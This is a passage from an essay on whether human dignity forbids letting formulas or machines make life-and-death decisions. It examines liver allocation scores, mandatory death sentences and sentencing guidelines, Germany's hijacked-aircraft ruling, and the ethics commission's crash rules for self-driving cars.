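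### The livers that doctors still allocate

The score does not apply to livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. These livers are about twice as likely to fail. The scheme offers them first to the transplant centre responsible for the donor's area, whose doctors may choose any suitable patient on their list. Most centres choose the patient in greatest need, but they also consider the condition of the liver, the patient's age and illness, and how long the organ will be without a blood supply.

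Such livers accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first ninety months. Over roughly the same period, surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers offered on the basis of the Transplant Benefit Score. Both methods are common, and a hospital may use both in the same week. Comparing outcomes can't show which method is better, because the two groups of livers differ.

This arrangement is a peacetime counterpart to Baker's example of the two air strikes. Suppose a patient misses out on a liver on Monday because of a ranking, and on Tuesday because a doctor preferred somebody else. The human-decider version of the objection implies that she has a complaint on Monday that she doesn't have on Tuesday. She might well see it the other way round, since a ranking cannot reflect a doctor's dislike of her. Or she might prefer the doctor, who could have noticed that she was unlike other patients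 with the same test results.

### What patients asked for

Patient groups had a chance to object to the computer's role when the scheme was reviewed. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, drew 103 signatures from patients and the public within a week. The organisations wanted independent experts to check the calculation and NHS Blood and Transplant to explain it openly. They also wanted the weight given to age reviewed, and more emphasis on the years younger people could gain beyond the five-year limit.

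Their other main request was that the scheme consider quality of life on the waiting list. One patient who had waited more than three years for a transplant at 39 wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." This change would make a patient's suffering before treatment count in their favour, unlike the use of quality of life that Harris attacked.

In their joint response, the organisations did not mention dignity or ask for a human to choose who gets each liver. They wanted "further discussion" of the livers that centres allocate, but did not say whether doctors should keep allocating them.

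One charity, PSC Support, did ask for more human choice. It represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. Its *NLOS*, a response to the draft review in September 2025, calls for individual appeals, selection of patients by transplant centres, or both. *NLOS* describes the livers that doctors allocate as a lifeline for some patients, because doctors can use them to offset the disadvantage these patients face under the score. The charity wanted doctors to keep allocating these livers until a new score had proved fair.

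The charity is asking for people to keep some discretion, but its reason is that the score treats its members badly. It also wants to keep the score and improve it, and says it is "essential that this number is visible to, and understood, by patients". Patients facing a long wait report great anxiety because they cannot understand or question their place in the ranking. Dignity may be part of what is at stake, although the charity does not use the word. A person who can ask for reasons and dispute them is treated as more than an item in a queue. Explanations and a way to appeal could give patients that standing even if a computer still made the first ranking.

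A recent dispute over hearts also concerned the content of the rules. British children ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or older. Doctors and families objected that children were waiting five times longer, and on 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant said it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

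### When people ignore the ranking

In the United States, a controversy over organ allocation arose because people had departed from a computer's ranking, which OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Updates Related to Transplant Oncology* calls a "match run". This document from the national transplant network also describes a board of transplant doctors who consider exception requests when the standard score does not reflect how urgently a patient needs a liver.

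The organisations that recover organs from donors sometimes skip patients on the match run, a practice known as out-of-sequence allocation. They say this helps them find a recipient before an organ becomes unusable, especially when surgeons have already declined it or seem likely to. By 2025, critics were attacking the practice because patients were losing their turn, often without finding out.

Departing from the ranking is not always wrong, because a rule that nobody can break may waste organs. Britain's fast-track offers serve much the same purpose, but the policy sets out when centres may choose the recipient. British surgeons who want to take a liver out of turn for a patient in immediate danger must first discuss it with the surgeons whose patients rank higher.

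Critics of out-of-sequence allocation think the ranking protects patients from other people's discretion. This is a problem for the view that human involvement makes a decision more respectful. Those who say dignity requires a human decider can reply that somebody who skips ten names to save time has not weighed ten people's lives. That is a good reply, but it means the objection depends on a kind of deliberation that busy people may not provide.

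### What the public accepts

In a 2023 paper, Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues reported a survey of the British public on a more ambitious use of computers, allocating livers with artificial intelligence (AI). They recruited 200 people online and excluded 28 who failed attention checks. The remaining 172 read short explanations of AI and rated its use in several areas of medicine on seven-point scales. Of these, 69.2% found AI acceptable in liver allocation, compared with 84.3% for medicine generally. Only 10.5% said it would make them less likely to donate their organs, though a fall in donations on that scale would lead to many deaths.

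Most participants expected AI to be more consistent than people (89%) and less biased (82%). But 73.3% thought it less likely to consider the nuances of individual cases, and 61.6% agreed that it would lead to the "dehumanisation of healthcare". Participants who expected dehumanisation were less likely to find AI acceptable, and this worry predicted whether people found it acceptable better than any other worry the researchers measured.

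Even so, the percentages overlap enough that at least 31% of participants must have expected dehumanisation and still found AI in liver allocation acceptable. They seem to have treated dehumanisation as a drawback that better decisions could justify, which is the weaker form of the dignity objection. Asked to divide 100 points among five qualities in a decision-maker, participants gave the most to accuracy and the fewest to empathy.

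The survey probably makes people look more favourable to AI than they are. The researchers deliberately did not ask participants to choose between AI and a human, because earlier studies had found that people tend to prefer the human when all else is equal. The sample was small, and many participants were probably thinking about the subject for the first time. The survey also did not test whether patients would feel less respected by a machine, though other experiments have.

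Participants agreed much more about keeping people in charge. Overall, 87.2% said a transplant committee should be able to overrule the AI, as did at least four-fifths of those who found its use acceptable. They wanted more control over a hypothetical AI than British surgeons have over the present score, since a surgeon can refuse a liver for the top-ranked patient but can't decide who gets it instead.

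## Mandatory death sentences and sentencing guidelines

Courts in several countries have struck down laws that required a death sentence for everyone convicted of a particular crime. None of these laws involved a machine, but the courts' reasons are close to the individual-consideration version of the dignity objection. This is a problem for the consistency argument, which depends on existing life-and-death rules being acceptable. American courts have been much more tolerant of fixed rules for prison sentences, including a table of numbers that for years largely determined how long federal prisoners served.

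### Woodson v. North Carolina

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down death sentences that juries had imposed without any standards to guide them. North Carolina responded by removing the jury's choice. Under a 1974 law, anyone guilty of first-degree murder "shall be punished with death". This included any premeditated killing and any killing during a robbery, rape, burglary or other serious crime. According to the state's lawyers, the legislature wanted to remove all discretion over sentences so that nobody could challenge the law under *Furman*. It hoped to replace arbitrary human judgement with a fixed rule, and people often give the same reason for using machines.

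The U.S. Supreme Court case *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) arose from a convenience store robbery in June 1974. James Tyrone Woodson had been drinking heavily that day. By the prosecution's account, Luby Waxton hit him and threatened to kill him if he didn't come along. Woodson stayed in the car as a lookout while Waxton shot the cashier dead. The law required a death sentence for both men. Leonard Tucker, who had gone into the store with Waxton, pleaded guilty to lesser offences, testified for the prosecution and got 20 to 30 years in prison. Waxton had asked for the same deal, but the prosecutor refused. The prosecutor therefore still had considerable discretion under a law that had removed the jury's discretion over sentencing.

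The court set aside both death sentences by five votes to four. Three of the five justices explained why the law violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. They argued that Americans had rejected mandatory death sentences long ago. Every state had them in 1791, but juries often acquitted guilty murderers to save them from execution, and in 1838 states began to let juries choose the sentence. The justices thought North Carolina had "simply papered over the problem" of unguided juries, because they expected juries there to go on acquitting some murderers, with no standards for deciding which ones and no court able to check them.

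Their remaining argument is closest to the dignity objection. They wrote that a process that ignores a defendant's character, record and circumstances leaves no room for "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind" and treats people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". The justices based the duty to consider each defendant on "the fundamental respect for humanity underlying the Eighth Amendment", citing a 1958 opinion that calls the dignity of man the amendment's basic concept.

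Only three justices endorsed this reasoning. The other two in the majority, William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional. The three left open whether a state could make death mandatory for a very narrow class of murders, such as those by prisoners serving life. In *Sumner v. Shuman* (1987), a majority of the court struck down a law of that kind.

### Rehnquist's dissent

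William Rehnquist thought the three justices had misread the history. A single juror could block a conviction, so acquittals did not show that society had rejected mandatory death sentences. Many people had accepted jury discretion because they hoped it would produce more convictions. Ten states had also passed mandatory laws after *Furman*, which suggests they did not find such laws indecent.

Rehnquist also found the court inconsistent, because on the same day it upheld a Georgia law that let juries spare a murderer without giving a reason. A murderer sentenced in North Carolina would now escape execution, while an identical one convicted on the same evidence in Georgia could still be executed. Rehnquist agreed that death differs from other punishments because it is irreversible, but he thought this called only for special care over the facts and the fairness of the trial. Nobody in this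 case disputed the facts or the trial's fairness, and the three justices accepted that death was not in itself a cruel punishment for murder.

They replied that a punishment can be acceptable for some murderers without being acceptable for every murderer. Woodson's case makes this persuasive, because a drunk lookout acting under a threat seems much less guilty than the man who fired the gun. Rehnquist's objection about equality is harder to answer. If juries may show mercy to individuals, two people who did the same thing will sometimes get different sentences, so a court that requires this discretion has to tolerate some of the arbitrariness it condemned in *Furman*.

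### Rulings outside the United States

The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that forbids arbitrary killing by the state. The Committee's *Communication No. 806/1998* (2000), usually called *Thompson v. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines*, concerned Eversley Thompson, who was sentenced to death for murdering a four-year-old girl. By his own account, he was at the gallows when his lawyer obtained a stay, fifteen minutes before he was due to be hanged.

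Saint Vincent imposed a mandatory death sentence for murder. The Committee objected that the sentence depended "solely upon the category of crime" and took no account of the defendant or the circumstances of the offence. It concluded that executing Thompson would be an arbitrary deprivation of life. It based this conclusion on the right to life and did not mention dignity in this part of its decision.

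The government pointed out that Thompson could ask for a pardon. The Committee thought this was inadequate protection, because officials who grant pardons may weigh many things that a court reviewing the case would not. This matters for machine decisions because Heyns would accept some programmed weapons if a human kept a real power to override them. The Committee's reasoning suggests that such a power doesn't make up for a rule that ignores the individual, at least if the person holding it need not examine the case properly.

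Five of the sixteen members who took part dissented. Lord Colville argued that the courts had not ignored individual circumstances, because a defendant who had acted in self-defence, under provocation or with diminished responsibility would not have been guilty of murder. David Kretzmer, joined by three others, argued that the treaty requires someone to consider the prisoner's circumstances before an execution, but that this need not be a court. He added that the majority's reasoning seemed to rule out minimum sentences for rape and drug dealing, which many countries accept. He found nothing in the treaty to support the possible reply that death is different and that courts should therefore have more discretion over death sentences than over others.

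Kenya's Supreme Court invoked dignity when it struck down the mandatory death sentence for murder in 2017. In a passage that appears in the High Court of Kenya's *Nickson Otieno Odero v Republic through ODPP* (2020), the Supreme Court said that "the dignity of the person is ignored" if someone receives a final and irrevocable sentence without any chance to plead mitigating circumstances. It kept death as the maximum penalty.

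Lower courts then began revising other mandatory sentences, including those for robbery with violence and sexual offences. In *Francis Karioko Muruatetu and Wilson Thirimbu Mwangi v Republic* (2021), the Supreme Court of Kenya directed them to stop. The 2017 ruling covered only murder, and anyone who objected to another mandatory sentence, even a death sentence, had to bring a separate challenge. The Court's directions list what judges should consider when they resentence a murderer, such as age, remorse and whether the killing was a response to gender-based violence, and end with "any other factor that the Court considers relevant".

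Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026) names seven countries where courts imposed mandatory death sentences in 2025: Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Trinidad and Tobago, and Yemen. Other countries keep them in law but did not use them that year. Trinidad and Tobago is the only country in the Americas that still has a mandatory death sentence for murder. It had 38 people on death row at the end of 2025, but could not execute 20 of them because they had been there for more than five years. A bill in Nigeria would extend the mandatory penalty to kidnapping.

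### Lawmakers and programmers

Heyns cites the *Thompson* decision in comparing lawmakers to the people who build autonomous weapons. A legislature that makes death mandatory decides in advance the sentence of everyone who will meet certain criteria, knowing nothing else about them. Heyns thinks someone who programs or activates an autonomous weapon does much the same, because the weapon responds generically to whatever its sensors detect. If the death penalty is ever acceptable, he argues, a judge must first conclude in the actual case that no other punishment would do.

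A great strength of the comparison is that a mandatory death sentence can be accurate, in the sense that everyone condemned under it did commit murder. *Woodson* and *Thompson* are therefore precedents for rejecting a rule about killing even when it is applied without error. Opponents of accurate autonomous weapons need to show that this position makes sense, and a court and a UN committee have taken it.

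But a sentence is supposed to reflect what someone deserves, so a defendant's childhood, motives or remorse may matter. By contrast, as Heyns himself notes, the law of war lets commanders target categories of people because of their status or conduct, without showing that each one poses an immediate threat. A 19-year-old conscript who hates the war is still a lawful target. Human soldiers therefore don't legally owe him the kind of consideration that Woodson was entitled to. Heyns wants them to go beyond the law and judge whether each attack is warranted, but he cannot derive that demand from the rulings on death sentences.

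A prisoner is also harmless while the court decides and can wait months for an answer. Few battlefield decisions allow that much time.

People took part at every stage of the cases that these rulings condemned. Prosecutors chose the charges, jurors found the facts and judges announced the sentences. But after a conviction, nobody in the courtroom could decide that this particular murderer should live. The rulings therefore support the individual-consideration version of the dignity objection much more than the human-decider version.

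Heyns extends the human-decider version of the dignity objection to courts. He calls it "unthinkable, even in the most authoritarian regime" that computers should have the final say over a death or prison sentence. He would object even if lawyers could not distinguish the computer's rulings from a judge's, because he regards justice as a strictly human affair. Many people share this intuition, but the case law on mandatory sentences does not supply an argument for it.

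### Life in prison for 672 grams

The three justices in *Woodson* limited their rule to the death penalty. They thought that tailoring prison sentences to the offender was enlightened policy, not a constitutional duty.

The Supreme Court enforced that limit in *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991). Ronald Harmelin had no previous felony convictions when police caught him with 672 grams of cocaine. Michigan law required life in prison without parole for anyone who possessed at least 650 grams. Harmelin argued that a judge should first have considered his circumstances, as in a capital case. By five votes to four, the court refused to extend that requirement beyond capital cases, reasoning that death differs in kind from every other punishment.

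The court later made an exception for children. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), it relied partly on *Woodson* to forbid mandatory life without parole for anyone under 18 at the time of the crime.

For adults, though, American law allows a state to imprison someone for life based on a drug's weight. If deciding by category always violates dignity, Harmelin had a strong complaint, since he would have avoided that sentence with 23 grams less. The court's position helps people who object only to machines that kill, but it is much less useful to Heyns, who wants human control over many other serious decisions.

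### How the federal grid works

The US federal sentencing guidelines are more like the British liver score than like North Carolina's law, because they combine many facts about each case. Congress created the US Sentencing Commission in 1984, and its guidelines took effect in November 1987.

The judge works out two numbers. The *offence level*, from 1 to 43, measures the seriousness of the crime. The *criminal history category*, from I to VI, depends mostly on earlier sentences. Together they identify one of 258 cells in a table, each containing a range of months in prison. Suppose a man brandishes a gun while robbing a shop of a small sum and later pleads guilty.

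| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Robbery | Level 20 |
| He brandished a gun | Add 5 |
| He accepted responsibility and pleaded guilty early | Subtract 3 |
| Final offence level | 22 |
| He has served two earlier prison sentences of several years, at 3 points each | 6 points, which is category III |
| Range for level 22 and category III | 51 to 63 months |

With no criminal record, his range would be 41 to 51 months. With the same record but a conviction at trial, it would usually be 70 to 87 months. First-degree murder starts at level 43, where the sentence in all six cells is life. The table never produces a death sentence. In federal capital cases, a jury decides whether to impose one.

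At first the range was binding. A judge could depart from it only for limited reasons, chiefly that the case had an important feature the commission had not adequately considered.

### Why the grid became advisory

The Supreme Court ended the binding system in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to sell it. At sentencing, the judge decided that Booker had probably dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. The facts before the jury would have allowed a sentence of at most 21 years and 10 months. The judge's extra findings moved Booker to a sentencing range that began at 30 years, and the judge sentenced him to that minimum.

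The court held that this violated the right to a jury trial. If a fact increases the maximum sentence the law allows, a jury must find it beyond reasonable doubt, unless the defendant admits it. The ruling was about who could supply the facts for the calculation, not about dignity. John Paul Stevens, one of the three justices who wrote the *Woodson* opinion, would have kept the guidelines binding and let juries find the necessary facts, but a different majority made them advisory.

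Neither critics nor defenders of the dignity objection should cite *Booker* as a ruling on whether sentencing by formula is acceptable. Stevens's position shows that the two rulings are compatible, since he could demand individual consideration before an execution and still accept a table that largely fixed a prison sentence.

Federal judges must still calculate the range correctly and take it into account. They then consider the purposes of punishment and the defendant's history and character. They may choose a sentence outside the range if they can justify it to an appeal court. In November 2025 the commission simplified the process by deleting the list of formal grounds for departing from the range. In recent years, fewer than half of federal sentences have fallen within the range.

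### The case for binding rules

Congress wanted guidelines because judges disagreed so much. In a 1974 experiment, fifty federal judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont read identical case files and said what sentence they would give. For one man convicted of extortion, their answers ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine.

The guidelines seem to have reduced such differences. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, estimated that the average sentences of two typical judges in the same courthouse differed by about 17% just before the guidelines and by about 11% in the years after. Courthouses usually assign cases at random, so over many cases their judges should see similar mixes of defendants. A lasting gap between two judges' averages is therefore due more to the judges than to the defendants.

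The gap between judges grew again after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that it had since doubled. The Sentencing Commission's study of thirty cities, *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), found that in most of them the length of a sentence depended increasingly on which judge got the case. Sentences also varied in Kenya when its courts began to resentence prisoners. The Supreme Court of Kenya complained in 2021 that the results lacked any harmony, since some prisoners got probation while others kept the maximum sentence.

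A defendant can reasonably feel insulted to learn that another judge in the same courthouse would have given her two years less. Many people consider equal treatment part of dignity, and a binding sentencing table protects it in a way that thoughtful judges using their own discretion cannot.

But applying a rule equally doesn't make it fair. When Booker was sentenced, the guidelines counted one gram of crack as heavily as 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most people convicted of crack offences were black. A judge who followed the guidelines applied that ratio in every crack case. Binding rules also give more power to prosecutors, who choose the charges, as Tucker's plea bargain in North Carolina had shown.

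Another difficulty is that judges may disagree for good reasons as well as bad ones. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on the statistical tools that some courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. These tools use only recorded facts, such as age and previous crimes. A judge can also notice things that no database contains, such as signs of remorse, but may be swayed by tiredness or a defendant's manner. Making judges follow a formula removes useful impressions along with irrelevant influences.

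The tools do not perform well enough to settle the argument. Researchers often measure them by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend. In the larger studies of tools used for sentencing, that chance ranged from 57% to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed results in studies comparing algorithms with human judges. They also found that adopting such tools had at most modest effects on courts' decisions, partly because judges often override them.

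### Would a finer formula pass?

Under North Carolina's law, almost nothing beyond the crime counted, so perhaps the objection in *Woodson* applies only to crude rules. The three justices complained that the law gave no weight to "relevant facets" of the offender's character and record. A formula could include many of these. If it subtracted points for youth, a minor role and acting under threat, it would have given Woodson and Waxton different scores. The justices also said that death's finality creates a greater need for reliability, which might even favour a consistent formula over a jury.

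Texas came close to trying this. Under a law that the Supreme Court upheld on the same day it decided *Woodson*, jurors answered up to three set questions, and the judge had to impose death if they answered yes to all of them. The court accepted the law because it understood the question about future dangerousness to leave room for mitigating evidence. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), it found that the questions did not always leave enough room. Johnny Paul Penry had an intellectual disability and had suffered severe abuse as a child. These facts might have made him less blameworthy, but under the Texas questions they mainly made him look more dangerous. Texas then added an open question asking jurors whether anything about the defendant or the crime justifies a life sentence instead.

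In its repair, Texas could have added a specific question about disability or abuse, but it chose one that lets jurors consider whatever they find important, as the last item on Kenya's list does. In an earlier case that Rehnquist quotes in his dissent, the Supreme Court had warned that "no list of circumstances would ever be really complete" and that identifying in advance which murderers should die was "beyond present human ability".

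Those are limits on what people can write into a statute. A learned model would not need a list, because it could process the whole trial record, along with the defendant's school reports and medical history, and respond to combinations of facts that no legislator had thought of. If the only objection to mandatory sentences were that they leave out relevant facts, such a model might avoid it, though philosophers disagree about whether using all that information would amount to treating someone as an individual.

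A tool that predicts reoffending can learn from records of who reoffended, but a model that issues death sentences would have no record of who deserved to die. It would have only the decisions of earlier juries, many of them made under a system the Supreme Court condemned. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for a machine to sentence people to death "more accurately" than a jury. Accuracy has a clearer meaning for a weapon that has to tell a soldier from a farmer.

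In *Woodson*, the Court also valued compassion, which raises a separate doubt about using even a more detailed sentencing formula. A program could recommend mercy more often than juries do, and that should satisfy anyone who thinks mercy is simply the correct response to certain facts. However good its record, though, it won't satisfy those who think mercy has to come from a person who could have chosen otherwise. The courts had no reason to choose between these views. They returned the decision to judges and juries when only people could consider a defendant's whole life, so their rulings are weak evidence against using a machine that could.

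## The hijacked-aircraft ruling and crash rules for self-driving cars

The courts that struck down mandatory death sentences mostly left the death penalty in place, provided that somebody considered each defendant individually. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further and held that human dignity forbids the state to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people aboard, however carefully anyone considers the decision. Germany later had to decide how driverless cars should behave when they can't avoid hitting someone, and a former judge of the same court led the commission that advised the government.

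### What the Aviation Security Act allowed

Germany's parliament passed the Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a smaller incident in Frankfurt. In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled above the city's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour, it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands.

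Under the Act, which took effect in January 2005, the air force first had to observe a suspicious plane, warn it and try to divert it. It could then force the plane to land or fire warning shots. If all this failed, Section 14(3) let the air force shoot the plane down, provided the circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way of stopping it. Only the defence minister, or a minister standing in, could give the order. Moller (2006), in *On treating persons as ends*, calls Section 14(3) the most controversial part of the Act.

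So a senior politician would have looked at the facts of a particular flight and decided whether the passengers died. That largely answers both the human-decider and individual-consideration versions of the dignity objection. If the Act violated dignity, it did so for some other reason.

Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the Act, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the case, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). The court let them sue because they flew often and could not reasonably be expected to wait until they were victims.

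The court voided section 14(3) on two grounds. The first was that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons against a disaster at home, which parliament could have changed by amendment. The second was dignity, which the constitution protects even against amendments.

### Objects of a rescue

German law allows parliament to limit the right to life by statute, which is why the police may sometimes shoot to kill, but it allows no such limit on dignity. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* explains that respect for dignity generally prevents the state from turning anyone into a "mere object", which is the object version of the dignity objection. Passengers on a hijacked plane can no longer control what happens to them. The hijackers already treat them as objects, and a state that shoots down the plane does the same, because "they are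 killed as a means to save others".

The court never compares the number of people on the plane with the number below. Under its reasoning, nothing can outweigh the passengers' dignity, including the number of people saved. The judges accept that the state must also protect the people on the ground, and that it usually has wide freedom to choose how. But it may use only constitutional means, and killing innocent passengers is unconstitutional even when it would save others.

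The court considered several arguments for the Act:

- Some people argued that anyone who boards a plane accepts the risk that the state will shoot it down. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- Others said that the passengers were doomed anyway. The court replied that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that officials could seldom be sure the passengers had no chance.
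- On another view, the passengers had become part of the weapon. The court thought this openly denied that they were human beings.
- A final argument was that citizens must sacrifice themselves if the state's survival depends on it. The court left open whether such a duty exists, because a hijacking of this kind does not threaten to destroy the constitutional order.

The judges also doubted that a minister would know enough to decide. A pilots' association told them that fighter pilots can see little of what is happening inside a hijacked plane, so the hijackers' aims can usually only be guessed. The cabin crews' organisation said the situation could change within seconds.

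Uncertainty strengthened the court's objection to the Act, but the objection would hold even with perfect information. The court called the deliberate killing of innocent passengers inconceivable "especially when such uncertainties exist", which suggests that it would be wrong without them too. Its answer to the claim that the passengers are doomed also applies when the claim is true. Heyns's objection likewise holds even if targeting is perfect.

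### A plane carrying only attackers

The court reached a different conclusion about a plane with only attackers on board. A person who flies at a crowded building has chosen to do so and can stop at any time. When the state shoots that person down, it holds them responsible for what they have chosen, and the court regards this as a way of respecting them as a subject. It does not turn them into an object. Because dignity is not at stake, the judges could weigh the attackers' lives against those of their intended victims, and they found the killing proportionate. (They still voided this part of the law, because the federal government lacked the power to pass it.)

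Uncertainty also matters less here, because suspects who mean no harm can easily show it by turning away or landing, while passengers have no control over where the plane goes.

The judges asked whether the attacker was responsible for the danger, not whether a missile treats him as an object or whether the person who fires it appreciates the value of his life. Their reasoning is close to Zając's reply that soldiers fire at people as threats. For autonomous weapons, this suggests that the object version protects bystanders much better than it protects combatants.

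### Criticisms of the ruling

In *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, Lepsius largely welcomes the result but criticises how the court reached it. The judges could have stopped once they had found that the federal government lacked the power to pass the law. Lepsius thinks they went on to dignity partly because the public expected it. Since a finding about dignity binds every later parliament, he would have the court make one only as a last resort.

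Lepsius also finds the court unclear about how dignity relates to life. Since the 1970s it had usually treated the two together, which made the right to life look almost as absolute as dignity. In this case dignity alone was decisive. If the judges had relied only on the right to life, the government could have argued that it was choosing the lesser evil, because people would die whatever it did. Lepsius approves of separating the two but says the court either lacked the courage to announce the change or did not notice it.

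Lepsius doubts that the Act would ever have saved anyone and calls it rather symbolic. Fighters would need about fifteen minutes to respond to an alarm and another fifteen to reach the plane, and an airliner can cross Germany in an hour. The court may therefore have given up very few lives to uphold the principle of dignity, fewer than it appears.

A more basic problem with the ruling is its claim that the state uses the passengers as a means. A surgeon who killed a healthy patient for his organs would be using him, because the plan would fail without his body. The passengers are in the way of the rescue but contribute nothing to it, since shooting down an empty plane would work just as well. The court's better argument is that the state disposes of innocent people's lives without their agreement. But that argument applies to many policies that put bystanders at risk, and it is incomplete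 without an explanation of why killing passengers is worse than leaving people on the ground to die.

Sorgner, in *Kant, Nietzsche and the Moral Prohibition*, rejects the principle behind the ruling, that it is always wrong to treat a person solely as a means, and wants German law to change. He notes that Germany used the same principle to ban peep shows, even when the dancer wanted to earn her living that way. That ban overrode the dancer's own choice, unlike the hijacked-aircraft ruling, which protected people who had no choice left.

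### The ethics commission on crashes

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a fourteen-member Ethics Commission to write guidelines for automated cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules.

The commission accepted from the start that these cars would kill people. It wanted the state to license them only if they did less harm than human drivers, but said that if they did, the remaining risks should not stop their introduction. It even thought that introducing them might be a moral duty. To this extent, its approach is closer to the economics of speed limits than to the aircraft ruling.

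It was much stricter about unavoidable collisions. Cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injuries to people. They must never distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. Under Rule 9, it is also "prohibited to offset victims against one another", but "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

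The commission did not think that software could replace a driver's conscience. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who suddenly sees children playing ahead and must either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. In a driverless car, a programmer would already have made that choice. Even if the choice were correct, an outsider would have decided on the driver's death without seeing the actual situation. The commission feared that people would no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death. This worry combines the individual-consideration and human-decider versions of the objection, yet the commission still recommended licensing the cars. It evidently regarded the loss of human judgement as a harm to limit rather than a reason for a ban.

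### Forgiving a driver and authorising a program

German lawyers were discussing such crashes by 1915. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) quotes a case that the jurist Josef Kohler published that year, in which a car can't stop in time and there are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right. Kohler asked whether the law should punish a driver who steers into one of them, and answered "certainly not". In 1951 another lawyer, Hans Welzel, described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and kills three workers, and Welzel did not blame the official either.

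Both men were asking how to judge a person after the event. The commission says a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. The constitutional court did not decide whether criminal law would condemn someone who shot down a hijacked plane without legal authority. German law can therefore refuse to authorize an act in advance and still excuse a person who commits it in desperation.

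A program can't use this compromise, because somebody must write the instruction beforehand and the car will follow it every time. The commission warns that courts' judgements about particular drivers "cannot readily be transformed" into general rules for software. This is a better argument for human decisions than the usual appeals to mercy, because it is based on something the law would lose if machines took over. But leaving the instruction out doesn't avoid the choice, since a car with no rule for steering will carry on towards whoever is in front of it.

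### From ten deaths to six

The commission's main argument for reducing injuries is that when the programmer writes the rule, nobody knows who the victims will be. Suppose a region has a million people and all its cars drive themselves. When a collision is unavoidable, the cars brake without changing direction, and these collisions kill ten people each year. Engineers propose that the cars also steer in whichever direction is likely to kill the fewest people.

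The new rule would cut expected deaths from ten to six. Eight of the ten would survive, but the cars would kill four people they would have missed before.

Whether everyone gains depends on who those four are likely to be. Suppose 100,000 of the inhabitants usually walk alone and the rest usually travel in groups.

| Rule | Deaths among 100,000 lone walkers | Deaths among the other 900,000 | Total |
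|---|---|---|---|
| Brake only | 1 (10 per million) | 9 (10 per million) | 10 |
| Brake and steer, equal risks | 0.6 (6 per million) | 5.4 (6 per million) | 6 |
| Brake and steer, danger shifts to lone walkers | 4 (40 per million) | 2 (about 2 per million) | 6 |

If the risks are equal, the rule reduces everyone's chance of dying by two-fifths. The commission says that such a rule could be justified without violating dignity, because it was beforehand in the interests of everyone, including the people it later kills. It compares the rule to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people who can't be identified in advance. In the bottom row, the same six deaths result from a rule that quadruples the danger to people who walk alone. The commission's argument doesn't apply to that rule, because the program must reduce every road user's risk "in equal measure". A real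 steering rule might well fail this test, since a car that steers toward the smallest group will often steer toward someone who is alone.

The commission's next paragraph raises a problem for the rule even if everyone faces equal risks. Suppose a car heading for three people turns onto the pavement and kills a woman who was in no danger. The rule was in her interests beforehand. But the commission refuses to conclude that anyone may sacrifice one person to save several, and it calls every killing by an autonomous vehicle a wrong "without exception".

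It then qualifies this as well. If several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save, it seems reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest. The members could not fully agree on this and recommended further study. Kirchmair concludes that they had no consistent explanation for their own rule.

Asking how a program reduces deaths clears up some of the confusion. A car might slow down near schools or brake sooner. If it is skidding and two groups are already in its path, it might steer away from the larger one. Or it might turn towards someone who was safe, as it did with the woman on the pavement. The commission can approve of the braking, and probably of the choice between two endangered groups, while rejecting the turn onto the pavement. This reading makes its position coherent, but the engineers then can't defend their rule just by showing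 that deaths fall from ten to six. They would have to explain how the four new victims came to be in the car's path.

The vaccination analogy doesn't settle the matter either, because a vaccine that harms someone was meant to protect that person, whereas the car turns towards the woman only to protect other people.

### Can the ruling and the commission both be right?

The commission says that lawmakers should respect the aircraft ruling, and it distinguishes crash programs from that case because the programs' victims are unknown in advance. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane either when parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. The people who challenged the Act were frequent flyers, and they might equally have been working in the building a plane was about to hit.

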